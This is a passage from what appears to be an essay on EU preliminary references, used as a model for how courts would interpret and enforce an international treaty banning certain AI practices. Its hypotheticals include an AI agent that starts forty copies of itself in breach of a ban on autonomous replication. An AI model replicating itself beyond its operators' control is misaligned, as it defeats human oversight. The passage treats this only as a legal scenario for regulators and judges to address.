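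On 8 September 2026 the Court of Justice decided two cases about such claims, which its press release *Liability for infringement of EU law* (2026) summarises. In the first (C-163/24), a Romanian farmer had sought EU aid for about 265 hectares. Officials accepted only 181 of them and rejected his application. In 2012 a Bucharest court refused to refer his case. The Court of Justice held that a failure to refer is never enough by itself to make a state liable. The national court must also have broken another EU rule, one intended to give individuals rights. The rules on measuring farmland protect the EU's budget, so the farmer could not rely on them.

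The second case (C-293/24) went better for the claimants. Employees of the Portuguese airline Air Atlantis lost their jobs when it closed in 1993. They argued that another airline, TAP, had taken over part of its business and should take them back. Portugal's Supreme Court rejected their claim in 2009 without referring the case to the Court of Justice. In September the Court of Justice identified three decisive signs of a serious breach: the answer was already apparent from earlier case law, the Supreme Court had departed from that case law without making a reference, and it must have known that a question about its approach was already pending before the Court of Justice. Thirty-three years after the employees lost their jobs, a Portuguese court must still confirm the breach and decide whether it caused their losses.

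If a national supreme court wrongly allowed emotion recognition at work, an employee could argue that the AI Act's ban exists to protect employees. A treaty ban on autonomous replication would protect the public as a whole, so a claimant might fail for the same reason as the Romanian farmer. Damages would therefore be least effective as a sanction for the mistakes that could do the most harm, so a treaty should not depend on them.

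Making judges personally liable for refusing a reference would also be a mistake, because fear of liability can lead them to refer questions they think they can answer themselves. In *Centro Petroli Roma* (C-386/24), Italy's Council of State thought a national rule on fuel warehouses was compatible with EU law, but referred the case twice at a company's request. By the second time, its judges worried that Italian law could make them personally liable if they refused. In June 2026 the Court of Justice ruled that judges may be liable only in exceptional cases, such as a serious violation of law or arbitrary conduct, and that judges who give reasons for refusing a reference cannot be liable merely because they refused.

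The Commission can sue a member state over its courts' conduct. In *Commission v France* (C-416/17) in 2018, the Court of Justice found for the first time that a state had broken EU law because its highest court had failed to refer a question. France's Conseil d'État had departed from an earlier ruling on dividend taxes in Britain, although the meaning of EU law was not obvious. Such cases are rare, but the Commission's pressure can work without a judgment. According to Nilsson's *Why National Courts Must Explain Non-Referral*, in 2006 Sweden became the first country to require reasons for refusing to refer, after the Commission had opened proceedings against it.

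People can also complain to the European Court of Human Rights. The European Convention on Human Rights gives nobody a right to a reference, but an unexplained refusal can breach the right to a fair trial. Nilsson lists seven judgments from 2014 to 2023 that found such a breach, two against Italy and one each against France, Greece, Lithuania, Romania and Slovenia. But a party must have asked for the reference, the case must concern a criminal charge or civil rights, and public authorities cannot complain. A market surveillance authority therefore could not complain if it lost because a supreme court misread an AI ban.

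That court checks whether judges gave reasons, not whether an exception applied. National constitutional courts can be more demanding and, as the Slovenian one shows, can annul a refusal. But a treaty's drafters could not assume that every country has such a court. In most of these procedures, judges who give a plausible but mistaken explanation run little risk.

### Why the parties cannot insist

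Hilpold argues that the weakness will remain as long as the parties have no right to a reference. They can ask for one, but the Court of Justice regards the procedure as a dialogue between courts that serves the uniformity of EU law. Hilpold's main worry about *Remling* is the exception for irrelevant questions. A national court decides what is relevant and need only explain its decision briefly, so a court that wants to keep a case can say that the answer would not affect the outcome.

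Advocate General Ćapeta would have trusted national judges more than the EU court did, and would have allowed summary reasons if the parties could understand from them why the national court had not referred the question. Courthouse News' *EU court raises the bar for avoiding referrals* quotes the Moroccan man's lawyer, Ellen Gelok, calling the decision "a wonderful ruling", although the Dutch court can still refuse to refer his case if it gives proper reasons.

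A full right to a reference would help a worker who suspects that a court has read an AI ban too narrowly. It would help a rich developer even more, who could demand a reference in every case and keep selling while waiting, unless ordered to stop. A treaty could instead let the losing party, including a regulator, ask the central court to review a refusal to refer. The central court would read a few pages and decide whether the national court should have referred the question. These reviews would be a heavy burden for a court that interprets all of EU law, but a court with a short list of prohibitions could probably manage them.

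### Who asks and who does not

The table uses the Court of Justice of the European Union's figures for references to the Court of Justice in 2025 and approximate populations.

| Country | References in 2025 | Population (millions) | References per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 42 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Austria | 47 | 9.2 | 5.1 |
| Italy | 110 | 59 | 1.9 |
| Netherlands | 35 | 18 | 1.9 |
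| Malta | 1 | 0.57 | 1.8 |
| Poland | 63 | 36.5 | 1.7 |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| Germany | 61 | 84 | 0.73 |
| Estonia | 1 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| Croatia | 1 | 3.9 | 0.26 |
| France | 17 | 69 | 0.25 |

Hilpold contrasts Italy's 110 references with the single ones from Croatia, Estonia, Luxembourg and Malta, and doubts that only one question worth asking arose in each of those countries. The doubt is fair, but the comparison favours large countries because it ignores population. Malta sent about as many references per person as Italy. France sent fewer per person than any other country except Cyprus, which sent none. These figures cover only one year, though, and a second Maltese reference would have doubled Malta's rate. Another 65 references, on subjects such as VAT and air passengers' rights, went to the General Court, 21 of them from Germany.

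Part of the difference comes from waves of similar cases. The Court of Justice attributes Italy's high number largely to questions about asylum, especially which countries of origin count as safe, and says that Poland's references mainly concern consumer contracts and credit. Italian judges may therefore have made more references because a politically charged dispute kept coming before them, rather than because they are keener on references in general than their neighbours.

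Whether a court refers a question also depends on lawyers. For *The Ghostwriters* (2022), the political scientist Tommaso Pavone interviewed hundreds of lawyers and judges in Italy, France and Germany. He found that many judges were reluctant to refer because they were overworked and knew little EU law, which fits Bobek's remark about self-preservation. Lawyers overcame this reluctance by looking for suitable test cases and drafting the questions themselves. These findings suggest that references about AI bans will come from places where a law firm, trade union or campaign group has decided to pursue them.

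Constitutional tradition may also explain some of the reluctance to refer, but it does not predict the 2025 figures well. Marlene Wind, a Danish political scientist, has linked the Nordic countries' low numbers to a belief that courts should not overrule parliaments. Denmark, Finland and Sweden sent 15 references between them that year, or about 0.7 per million people. But Germany, which has one of the world's most powerful constitutional courts, sent hardly more per person. The Netherlands, whose constitution bars judges from reviewing whether Acts of Parliament comply with it, sent nearly three times as many.

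Judges also use references against each other. Karen Alter, another political scientist, has argued that lower courts embraced the procedure partly because it let them escape the case law of higher courts. The Slovenian Supreme Court tried something similar against the Constitutional Court. Such rivalry can be useful because it leads courts to refer questions that a united judiciary might not.

These differences are a reason an AI treaty should not rely entirely on judges' willingness to refer questions. French courts refer few, and France is home to Mistral, one of Europe's leading AI developers. A country could host much of an industry and refer few questions about the bans that apply to it, even if no one intended to protect the industry.

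### East German binoculars

EU law already requires even a lower court to refer in one situation, which depends on the answer the judge wants to give. Heinz Frost, a German dealer in photographic goods, bought binoculars made in East Germany from traders in Denmark and Britain. German customs first let them in free of duty, then decided he owed it. The local office would have waived the duty because the original error was its own, but the Commission had to approve a waiver of this size, and in 1983 it refused. Frost received a bill for more than 64,000 marks.

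A tax court in Hamburg thought the Commission's decision was probably invalid and asked the Court of Justice whether it could declare the decision invalid itself. The tax court's judgment was open to appeal, and under the text of the Treaty such a court "may" refer a question about validity, just as it may refer one about interpretation. The Advocate General's opinion in *Foto-Frost v Hauptzollamt Lübeck-Ost* (1987) called the issue one of the thorniest the Court had ever faced. Supporters of letting lower courts decide argued that this would spare the Court a large number of references, that a mistake would affect only one case, and that a higher court could correct it. The opinion still recommended reserving the power for the Court of Justice, with one exception, although it cited at least ten national judgments that pointed the other way in some form.

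*Judgment of the Court of Justice, Foto-Frost, Case 314/85* (1987) held that a national court may examine an EU measure and conclude that it is valid, but only the Court of Justice may declare it invalid. If national courts could do so, the same measure might apply in one country but not in another. The Treaty also gave the Court of Justice the exclusive power to annul EU measures challenged directly, so it would have been inconsistent to let a national tax court do much the same thing indirectly. The Court of Justice then declared the Commission's decision about the binoculars invalid.

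The Court of Justice held in 2005, in a case about sugar imports (C-461/03), that national courts must refer a question about the invalidity of an EU measure even if the Court has already struck down a nearly identical one. In urgent cases, a national court that has referred a question about an EU regulation can suspend a national measure based on that regulation while it waits for the answer, according to an extract on the legal database Lexploria.

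### A one-sided duty for AI red lines

A treaty could apply the same idea to the meaning of a prohibition. A national court could rule on its own that a ban covers a disputed system, but it would have to ask the central court before ruling that the ban does not, even if the parties could still appeal. Nobody appears to have adopted such a rule for AI, so what follows is reasoning about how to design one.

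The argument for a one-sided duty is that the two possible mistakes have different consequences. If a judge wrongly bans an AI agent, its developer loses money and has a strong reason to appeal. If a judge wrongly decides that forty copies of an agent do not count as autonomous replication, the copies keep running, other developers will rely on the ruling, and the people at risk may never hear about the case. Judges in the developer's home country may also face pressure to be lenient, and the duty would stop them from clearing a system alone.

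Some invented numbers illustrate the burden the duty might impose. In this example, national courts hear 200 disputes a year about what the bans mean. If all were referred, the central court would find 140 of the systems banned and 60 lawful. National judges would reach the same answer four times out of five. The table leaves out appeals and treats the central court as always right.

| Rule | References a year | Banned systems allowed | Lawful systems banned |
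|---|---|---|---|
| Courts never refer | 0 | 28 | 12 |
| Courts must refer before clearing a system | 76 | 0 | 12 |
| The same duty, but one judge in four avoids it by applying the ban | 57 | 0 | 24 |
| Courts must refer every dispute | 200 | 0 | 0 |

Under the one-sided duty, judges refer the 76 systems they are inclined to clear, 48 of which are lawful. Those 76 references are far fewer than the 580 the Court of Justice received in 2025, and the number should fall as the central court's answers accumulate. Over-prohibition is a larger problem than the caseload. A busy judge can finish a case today by applying the ban, but must wait more than a year for permission to clear the system, so judges will sometimes apply the ban. If they do so in a quarter of these cases, the number of lawful systems that courts ban doubles to 24. Another 36 lawful systems have to wait for an answer.

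This would not be worthwhile for the ban on manipulative chatbots, where a mistaken ruling does limited harm and a later one can correct it. It could be worthwhile for a ban on autonomous replication, where a single mistake might be impossible to undo. The duty to refer should therefore apply only to the few prohibitions meant to prevent catastrophic or irreversible harm. For the other prohibitions, the EU's ordinary rule is probably good enough, provided courts give written reasons whenever they refuse to refer a question.

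Even a narrow version of this duty would need safeguards. If a competitor could make any system "disputed" just by alleging a breach, courts would have to send absurd questions to the central court. To prevent this, the duty could begin only when a regulator has acted against the system or the judge finds the case for a ban reasonably arguable. To protect developers, courts of last instance should also keep the ordinary duty to refer, whichever way they intend to rule. Otherwise, a supreme court that applied a ban too broadly would never have to refer the question.

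Criminal trials are harder. No defendant should have to stay in prison because a judge needs a foreign court's permission to acquit. The judge could acquit because the ban was unclear, and separately ask the central court whether the AI system may stay in use.

Judges could still avoid the duty through their findings of fact. A judge who wanted to clear the agent could find that its operator had approved all forty copies, which would leave no question about the word "autonomous" to refer. This is close to the loophole Hilpold sees in the exception for irrelevant questions, and no rule about references can close it completely. It would help if the regulator could appeal against such findings, with access to the developer's records.

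The duty would also change which cases the central court sees. Every compulsory reference would concern a system that a national judge already thought lawful. A court that mostly hears cases about products that are easy to defend may gradually read a ban too narrowly, so regulators should be able to bring it cases about products that are harder to defend.

Governments with large AI industries would resist this. It is hard to imagine the US Senate approving a treaty under which a federal judge in California could rule against an American developer without asking an international court, but would need that court's answer before ruling in the developer's favour. These governments might accept it for a single ban on something none of their companies wants to sell.

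## Getting the answer in time

A judge who asks the Court of Justice what an AI ban means will probably wait about a year and a half for the answer. Preliminary rulings took 16.9 months on average in 2025, down from 17.2 in 2024, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*. The average has hardly changed since 2021. It covers only the time the case spends in Luxembourg, not the months the national court spends on it before and after.

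Delay is an old complaint. The *Final report* of ACA-Europe, an association of the EU's highest administrative courts, gives the average wait for a preliminary ruling in 2007 as 19.3 months. It also cites a 1987 warning by Thijmen Koopmans, then a judge at the Court, that the procedure could become a victim of its own success.

### Where the months go

A reference goes through translation, written comments, the judge-rapporteur's report, in some cases a hearing and an Advocate General's opinion, and then the judges' deliberations. The Court of Justice of the European Union's guide to the procedure, *The Court of Justice*, gives the period for comments as two months plus ten days. The Court decides how many judges will hear the case only after it has the report. An opinion normally comes a few months after the hearing, and the judges then deliberate in French, without interpreters.

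*Timeline preliminary reference proceedings before the ECJ*, from the Dutch law firm Houthoff, estimates that a reference takes 14 to 18 months in total. The law fixes the time for written comments and gives the parties three weeks to request a hearing, which together take about three months. Two later intervals, each four to six months long, together make up more than half of the total.

At the end of 2025, 841 of the Court's 1,322 pending cases, or 64%, had no chamber of judges yet. When cases move through a court at a steady rate, the share of cases at a given stage is roughly the share of time that each case spends there. A typical case would therefore spend ten or eleven months at the Court before it decides how many judges will hear the case. This is only a rough estimate, because it mixes all types of cases and the number of pending cases was growing. But it suggests that a treaty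 court could save more time by shortening the early stages than by hurrying its judges.

Translation is an obvious place to look for time savings. The Court of Justice of the European Union's translation service received about 1.4 million pages in 2025 and had 313,926 pages waiting at the end of the year, according to the Court's *Annual management report 2025* (2026). At the 2025 rate, that backlog is 2.7 months' work. The year's load would have exceeded two million pages without measures such as summarising long requests and limiting the length of opinions.

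A treaty court could work in two languages, as the International Court of Justice does with English and French. National courts would then have to arrange their own translations, and a mistranslated question about what "autonomous" means could produce a useless answer. Even so, two languages would suit a treaty on fast-moving technology better than 24, because less translation should mean faster answers.

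Governments also cause delay by leaving judges' seats empty. One judge left the Court in February 2024 and still had no successor two years later, when the deputy registrar, Gaudissart, reviewed the 2025 figures. Another died in June 2024 and was not replaced for a year. Gaudissart notes in *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice* that the Court cannot control these vacancies, though they affect how many cases the judges finish.

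The first questions about an AI ban will probably take longer than average. The Court asked for an Advocate General's opinion in only 31% of the cases it closed in 2025, and Gaudissart attributes the low share mainly to a lack of new points of law. A ban that the Court has never interpreted raises mostly new points, so an opinion is more likely. Complicated economic cases have also tended to be slow. Diritti Comparati's 2017 blog post *Interesting report on CJEU case handling by the EU Court of Auditors* reports that references about competition and public contracts in the auditors' sample usually took two to two and a half years.

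### A queue of twenty months

The Court of Justice closed 774 cases of all types in 2025. At that rate, it would need about twenty months to clear the 1,322 cases pending at the end of the year if no new ones arrived (1,322 ÷ 774 × 12 ≈ 20.5). For references alone, the figure is about sixteen and a half months (772 ÷ 561 × 12 ≈ 16.5). This is close to the actual average time a reference takes, as expected when the length of the queue is roughly stable.

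The whole list grew by 115 cases during the year, but only 19 were references. Most of the others were appeals against General Court judgments, which compete with references for the same judges' time. To answer references in six months at its current pace, the Court would have to cut its queue from 772 to about 280.

The EU's main remedy has been to move some references to the General Court. Since October 2024, it has answered questions in six fields: VAT, excise duties, the customs code, the tariff classification of goods, compensation for air and other passengers, and emissions trading. National judges still send every request to the Court of Justice, which passes on those that fall entirely within the six fields. If an answer from the General Court seriously threatens the consistency of EU law, the First Advocate General has a month to propose that the Court of Justice review it.

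The General Court closed 16 references in 2025, five of them by judgment. Those five took 10.9 months on average, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *An administration at the service of justice*, which presents the reform as a success. That average is flattering because the General Court received its first reference in October 2024, so by the end of 2025 it could not have finished any that needed more than fifteen months. By then it had closed 17 of 84 references, none of them with a hearing or an opinion in 2025.

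The reform helps only indirectly with AI bans. The legislators transferred fields that are easy to separate from the rest of EU law and in which the Court of Justice had already decided many cases. Article 5 of the AI Act meets neither condition. Even after the transfer, the Court of Justice received more references in 2025 than in any of the previous four years.

A treaty court would start with no backlog and could try to keep the number of pending cases low. If it received 76 references a year, as in the earlier example of a one-sided duty, and wanted to answer each in six months, it could have at most about 38 pending at once. It could also borrow the EU's simplified procedure, which lets the Court of Justice answer by a short order if it has already answered an identical question or the answer is clear. That procedure would save little time in the first years, when every question is new.

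### What can change during a reference

The Budapest court's questions about Google's Gemini chatbot reached Luxembourg on 3 April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Budapest District Court referred questions to Court of Justice*. The Court heard the parties on 10 March 2026. Hengeler Mueller (2026), the law firm representing Google, expected at the time that the Advocate General's opinion would come on 3 September, but it came two months after that date. The judges were only then beginning to deliberate, 19 months after the questions arrived. Mondaq's *First ever CJEU case on generative AI and copyright* (2025) predicted in July 2025 that no ruling would come before 2027, which now looks right.

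According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the publisher's complaint covers answers the chatbot gave between June 2023 and May 2024. Google still called the product Bard at the start of that period. If the judgment comes in spring 2027, the oldest of those answers will be nearly four years old.

AI systems improved a great deal just between the hearing and the opinion. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test that requires players to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of the games and the leading AI models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

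By the time the judges answer a question about an AI system, its developer may have replaced it with a far more capable one, but the answer can still be useful. A system's score on a set of games doesn't change what "emotions" means, and a ruling that scoring a person's warmth counts as inferring emotions would also apply to a much better program in 2029. National courts still rely on exceptions that the Court of Justice set out in 1982 in a dispute about wool.

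Rulings that depend on how a system works will become outdated sooner. The Advocate General's proposed answer in the Gemini case depends on how a chatbot retrieves and reuses articles, so a new way of finding news could make part of that answer irrelevant. Judges can reduce this problem by explaining a rule's purpose and the test that follows from it, without listing techniques.

Long waits harm the parties more than they harm the law. If a product sells for only a year before something better replaces it, a temporary ban of seventeen months keeps it off the market for its whole commercial life. If the product is temporarily allowed instead and does its harm in the first year, a later ban comes too late to prevent that harm.

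### Asking for a faster answer

National judges can ask the Court of Justice to hurry. It has two fast procedures, and the table compares them with the ordinary one.

| Procedure | Average length in 2025 | Requests granted, 2021–2025 | Requests refused, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reference | 16.9 months | n/a | n/a |
| Expedited procedure | 7.4 months | 15 | 159 |
| Urgent procedure | 3.4 months | 28 | 67 |

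The Court granted about three in ten of the requests it decided for the urgent procedure, and fewer than one in ten for the expedited procedure. The table leaves out requests that ended without a decision, and the figures for expedited requests include a few from other types of case.

The urgent procedure is the quickest because special chambers of five judges handle the cases and most of the governments and institutions involved take part only in the hearing. But it covers only police and judicial cooperation, visas, asylum, immigration and related matters, so a dispute about emotion recognition in a call centre would not qualify. Most cases concern people in detention or the custody of young children. If police in one country used live facial recognition to find a suspect and arrested him under a warrant from another country, a judge might be able to use the urgent procedure by combining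 a question about the AI ban with one about the warrant.

The expedited procedure is open to references in any field. It shortens every deadline and puts the case ahead of others. The Court's president decides whether to use it, and can do so without a request, as he did in a 2025 case about protection for displaced people. Presidents have repeatedly refused when the only argument was that many people were affected or that a lot of money was at stake. A company losing sales because of an order would therefore probably have to go through the ordinary procedure. A judge asking about an AI agent that was still copying itself would have a much better argument for an expedited ruling.

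The Court of Justice cannot fast-track more cases without delaying the others. It used the urgent procedure only four times in 2025, although judges or parties asked for some form of faster treatment in 88 cases.

A treaty court with few cases could treat every question about a catastrophic risk as urgent. The EU's record suggests that a court can hold a hearing and give a reasoned answer in three or four months. The shorter deadlines elsewhere do not involve a court. For example, the AI Act allows 60 days for a safeguard decision, and MIRI's draft treaty gives a state 36 hours and then five days to respond.

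The urgent procedure saves time partly by restricting written comments, so the court could miss a correction it needs. In a case about replication, a government's engineers might use those comments to point out that the national judge has misunderstood how the agent works. The court could limit the damage from a mistake by answering the national judge quickly and agreeing to reconsider the answer, with full written comments, if another court asks the same question within a year.

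### Who bears the cost of waiting

The Court of Justice charges no fee, so the parties' direct costs are mostly lawyers' fees. The greater harm occurs while the case is pending. The company loses sales if the regulator's order stays in force, and the people the ban protects remain exposed if it does not.

National law usually decides which of these happens. In Germany, a lawsuit against an administrative order generally suspends it, unless a statute or the authority provides otherwise. In France, the order generally remains in force unless a judge suspends it. A company that received the same order in both countries might therefore keep selling its tone-scoring program in Germany but have to withdraw it in France while both courts waited for the same answer.

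A large company can survive a long wait in either country, but a start-up with enough money for twelve months cannot survive seventeen without its main product, and may have to accept a doubtful reading of the ban to stay in business. Employees are also in a weak position, because nobody can undo a year of being watched, even if a court may be able to order the employer to pay a bonus that someone lost because of the program.

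The wait also affects people outside the case. Other national courts may pause similar disputes until the answer arrives, and competitors have to decide whether to launch products that could soon be illegal. The prospect of a long delay may discourage judges from referring questions, since each reference leaves an unfinished case on their list and they may have to explain to the parties why it has not moved in a year.

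### Temporary orders from national courts

While a preliminary reference is pending, the national court is responsible for protecting people. Two judgments from the early 1990s set out what EU law requires of that court.

*Factortame* began when Britain passed a law in 1988 to keep mostly Spanish-owned fishing boats off its register. The owners argued that the law breached European rules and asked the English courts to suspend it until the Court of Justice had ruled. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found that English law gave judges no power to do this and asked the Court of Justice whether European law did.

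In June 1990 the Court of Justice answered that a national court must set aside a national rule if that rule is the only thing preventing it from granting temporary protection. It reasoned that references would lose much of their value if judges could not protect the parties' rights while waiting for an answer. The House of Lords suspended the disputed conditions that year, and in July 1991 the Court of Justice ruled that the nationality requirements were unlawful.

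*Factortame* requires national courts to have the power to grant interim relief but leaves the conditions for using it largely to national law. Those conditions may not make protection impossible in practice, or harder to get than in a similar case under domestic law.

In *Zuckerfabrik*, a German sugar producer objected to a levy that an EU regulation required. This was a different problem, because the producer wanted a national court to suspend a measure that carried out EU law. In February 1991 the Court of Justice allowed this on four conditions:

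1. The national court has serious doubts about whether the EU rule is valid.
2. It refers the question of validity to the Court of Justice, unless the question is already there.
3. The matter is urgent, because the person asking would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable damage before the ruling.
4. The national court takes due account of the EU's interest in having its rules applied.

Losing money does not normally count as irreparable damage, because it can be repaid later. The national court may also require the company to provide a deposit or other guarantee.

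The conditions for temporary protection would depend on what the maker of the tone-scoring program argued. If it argued only that the ban on inferring emotions does not cover a warmth score, the judge would apply the national rules. If it argued that the ban itself was invalid, the judge would apply the *Zuckerfabrik* conditions, and lost sales would probably not be enough to meet them. The maker would have a better chance if it could show that it would go bankrupt before the answer came.

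A treaty on AI red lines would need similar rules, because some national courts may lack the necessary powers, as the English courts did in 1989. Judges should be able to suspend a regulator's order, and to stop a system temporarily when the regulator has done nothing.

### Banned or allowed until the answer

Suppose the market surveillance authority orders the company to stop selling its tone-scoring program on 1 March 2027. The judge spends four months hearing experts and refers the question to the Court of Justice on 1 July. The answer takes 16.9 months, the average, and arrives in late November 2028. The judge decides the case three months later, almost two years after the order.

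Suppose also that the program earns 300,000 euros a month and scores 10,000 employees. These figures are invented. The table shows the consequences of a mistake under each default, and how much a faster answer would reduce them.

| Length of the reference | Time from order to final judgment | Banned until the answer, but lawful: revenue lost | Allowed until the answer, but illegal: months of scoring, added up over all employees |
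|---|---|---|---|
| 16.9 months (ordinary) | 23.9 months | €7.2 million | 239,000 |
| 7.4 months (expedited) | 14.4 months | €4.3 million | 144,000 |
| 3.4 months (urgent) | 10.4 months | €3.1 million | 104,000 |

The urgent procedure would not cover this dispute, but it suggests how quickly a treaty court could answer. A faster answer reduces the harm under both defaults, whereas the choice of default only determines who suffers it. Every row includes the national court's own seven months, so a treaty that set deadlines only for the central court would address only part of the delay.

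The two losses are hard to compare. Lost revenue overstates the company's loss, because the company also saves the cost of serving those customers. And people will disagree about how bad it is for a program to score a worker's voice for a month.

In a 1987 case about film distribution, the English judge Leonard Hoffmann suggested that a court in this position should choose whichever course carries the lower risk of injustice if it turns out to be wrong. A simple formula expresses the idea. Let *p* be the probability that the ban covers the system, *H* the harm from wrongly allowing it during the wait, and *L* the loss from wrongly banning it. The judge should stop the system if

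*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, which is the same as *p* > *L* / (*L* + *H*).

If the harm and the loss are equally large, the judge should stop the system only when the ban more likely than not covers it. If the harm would be 99 times the loss, a probability just above 1% is enough. For the tone-scoring program, the harm and the loss are probably close enough that the judge should decide on the strength of each side's case. For an AI agent that has started forty copies of itself and may start more, the harm could be so much greater than the loss that the judge should stop it even if the regulator will probably lose the case.

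The formula's weakness is that nobody knows *H* for a catastrophe that has never happened. A regulator could justify stopping almost any system by imagining a large enough disaster, while a developer could defend almost any system by dismissing the disaster as unrealistic. It would be better for the treaty to settle in advance whether a disputed system may run while the case is pending. If the prohibition is one of the few meant to prevent catastrophic or irreversible harm, the system should stay off until the central court answers. For other prohibitions, the national judge should weigh the two risks in each case.

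A product kept off the market for two years would not recover, even if its developer won the case. A rival country's regulator could exploit this by bringing weak cases against foreign systems. A regulator should therefore have to persuade a judge within a couple of weeks that its case is reasonably arguable. The central court should treat the reference as urgent and review the temporary ban every few months until it answers. The ban should not expire automatically, although that would be simpler, because a dangerous system could then restart just because the judges were slow.

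Compensation is another possible safeguard. English courts usually make a private claimant who wants a temporary injunction promise to cover the other side's losses if the injunction turns out to be unjustified. They seldom require this of public authorities enforcing the law, who might otherwise be afraid to act. The same fear would deter some AI regulators. A government could easily repay six months of the tone-scoring program's revenue, 1.8 million euros, but a small country's regulator would hardly dare to stop a system that earned a billion a month. If the parties to the treaty paid into a common fund, the regulator could act without risking its own budget.

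Judges can also choose something between a complete ban and complete freedom. A court could let call centres keep the program but forbid them to use its scores for bonuses or show them to managers. It could let the agent's existing copies finish their work on isolated machines but forbid any new ones. Such orders reduce both the harm and the loss, so they are often better than either default. However, their value depends on how well compliance can be checked. A labour inspector can find out whether managers still see the scores, but finding a forty-first copy would require access to the developer's servers and to those of every company that rents it computing power.

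## Making the answer bind, and what happens when a state rejects it

A judge who asks the Court of Justice about a tone-scoring program must follow the answer, even if the judge and the parties all disagree with it. The judge may send another question if the answer is unclear, but may not give "infer emotions" a different meaning.

The Treaty does not say whether the answer binds other courts too. The Court of Justice settled that in two cases. In *Da Costa* (1963), three importers in the Netherlands raised a point the Court had decided seven weeks earlier in *Van Gend en Loos*. The Court repeated its answer and laid the basis for the later *CILFIT* exception for questions it has already answered, though any court may still ask again. *International Chemical Corporation* (1981) concerned the validity of an EU regulation that had made producers of animal feed buy surplus skimmed-milk powder.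 The Court had already declared the regulation invalid in another company's case, and an Italian court asked whether it could rely on that ruling. The Court replied that the ruling was addressed only to the court that had asked for it, but gave every other court sufficient reason to treat the regulation as void.

In a note in its press release *EU citizenship* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union describes its rulings as "similarly binding on other national courts or tribunals" that face a similar issue. A judge in Lisbon hearing a case about a similar program would therefore have to give "emotions" the same meaning or ask the Court to reconsider.

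### Effects on the past

An interpretation explains what a rule has meant since it took effect, so it normally also applies to earlier events. If the Court ruled in late 2028 that a warmth score infers emotions, the ban would have covered such scores since February 2025, and regulators could fine companies for sales they made before the ruling.

The Court can limit this effect but rarely does. In *Defrenne* (1976) it held that workers could rely directly on the Treaty's guarantee of equal pay for women and men. Britain and Ireland had warned about the cost of back pay, so the Court barred claims for earlier periods, except by people who had already made a claim.

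In *Lin II*, a Romanian case about the time limits for prosecuting VAT fraud, the defendants had a strong argument that an earlier ruling had surprised them. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected it because people could have foreseen its reading of the law even before Romania joined the EU, according to the Court's digest of its July 2026 case law. But EU law does not require national courts to reopen final judgments that conflict with the ruling unless national law already lets them.

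Few developers could have foreseen in 2025 whether the court would count warmth as an emotion. A treaty could therefore apply each of the court's answers immediately to orders that stop a system, but to fines only where a careful developer could have expected the court's interpretation. Developers would then have less reason to be cautious while a word's meaning was unclear, but limiting the exemption from fines to those who had followed a technical office's provisional guidance would remove most of that problem.

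### Why national judges obey

A binding answer would achieve little if a national law could override it. Under the principle of primacy, EU law prevails over conflicting national law. The Court of Justice established this in *Costa v ENEL* (1964), a dispute about a small Italian electricity bill. The founding treaties did not mention primacy, and it still appears only in a declaration attached to the Treaty of Lisbon.

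In *Simmenthal* (1978), the Court added that every national judge must set aside a national law that conflicts with EU law, without waiting for parliament to repeal it or a constitutional court to strike it down. If a parliament passed a law allowing call centres to score their employees' emotions, even a junior judge would have to ignore it. The EU has no police to enforce its Court's answers, so it depends on judges whom the states appoint and pay.

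The Court cannot fine anyone in a preliminary reference. If national judges do not comply with its ruling, the Commission can sue their state, which can lead to a large fine. In October 2021, in a case brought by the Commission, the Court ordered Poland to pay a million euros a day because it had not suspended a disciplinary system for judges.

Lenaerts defends primacy as necessary for equality between the member states. If one country's courts could set aside the rules they disliked, the other countries would still be bound by obligations that it had escaped. National constitutional courts mostly accept primacy in everyday cases, but several reserve the right to refuse it in exceptional ones.

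### Germany and the bond purchases

Germany's constitutional court used that right in 2020. In July 2017 it had asked the Court of Justice whether the European Central Bank had exceeded its powers by buying government bonds, a programme that grew to more than two trillion euros. The Court of Justice answered in December 2018 that the bank had not.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020) explains why the German judges rejected the answer. They accepted that they must normally follow the Court of Justice, even against weighty arguments, as long as it uses recognised legal methods and does not decide arbitrarily. But they thought it had ignored the programme's effects on savers, tenants, homeowners and banks when it assessed whether the purchases were proportionate. They called that part of its review "not comprehensible"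 and concluded that it did not bind them because it exceeded the Court of Justice's powers. They ruled that Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, must stop taking part within three months unless the European Central Bank showed that it had weighed these effects. The judges did follow the answer on a separate question, whether the purchases illegally financed governments, despite considerable doubts.

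The European Central Bank supplied documents, the German government and parliament declared themselves satisfied, and the Bundesbank kept buying. *All's well that ends well* (Giegerich, 2021) describes how the dispute ended. In April 2021 the German constitutional court rejected applications to enforce its own judgment. The Commission started proceedings against Germany in June and dropped them in December, after the German government recognised the Court of Justice's decisions as final and promised to do all it could to prevent another refusal. Giegerich calls this a complete disavowal of the judgment, but notes that a government can do little to restrain its own constitutional court. He criticises the German judges for not even considering a second reference, which would have let the Court of Justice fill the gap in its reasoning.

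### Denmark and a severance payment

In Denmark, a company called Ajos dismissed a 60-year-old man who had worked there for 25 years. It refused him a severance payment of three months' salary because he was entitled to a pension from the company's scheme, although he went on working elsewhere. A Danish statute allowed the refusal, but in 2010 the Court of Justice had found that the same rule discriminated against older workers.

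The earlier case involved a public employer. Denmark's Supreme Court asked whether a private company that had relied on the statute could still do so. In April 2016 the Court of Justice answered that it could not. Danish judges had to interpret the statute in line with EU law or, if that was impossible, set it aside.

In December 2016 the Danish judges found the statute too clear to reinterpret, and they also refused to set it aside. By eight to one, they held that the Danish law on joining the EU did not give an unwritten EU principle against age discrimination priority over a statute in a dispute between private parties. They said that setting the statute aside would exceed their powers under the Danish constitution. Ajos won the case, but Parliament had already repealed the rule in 2015, so the refusal affected few later cases. The Commission did not take Denmark to court over it.

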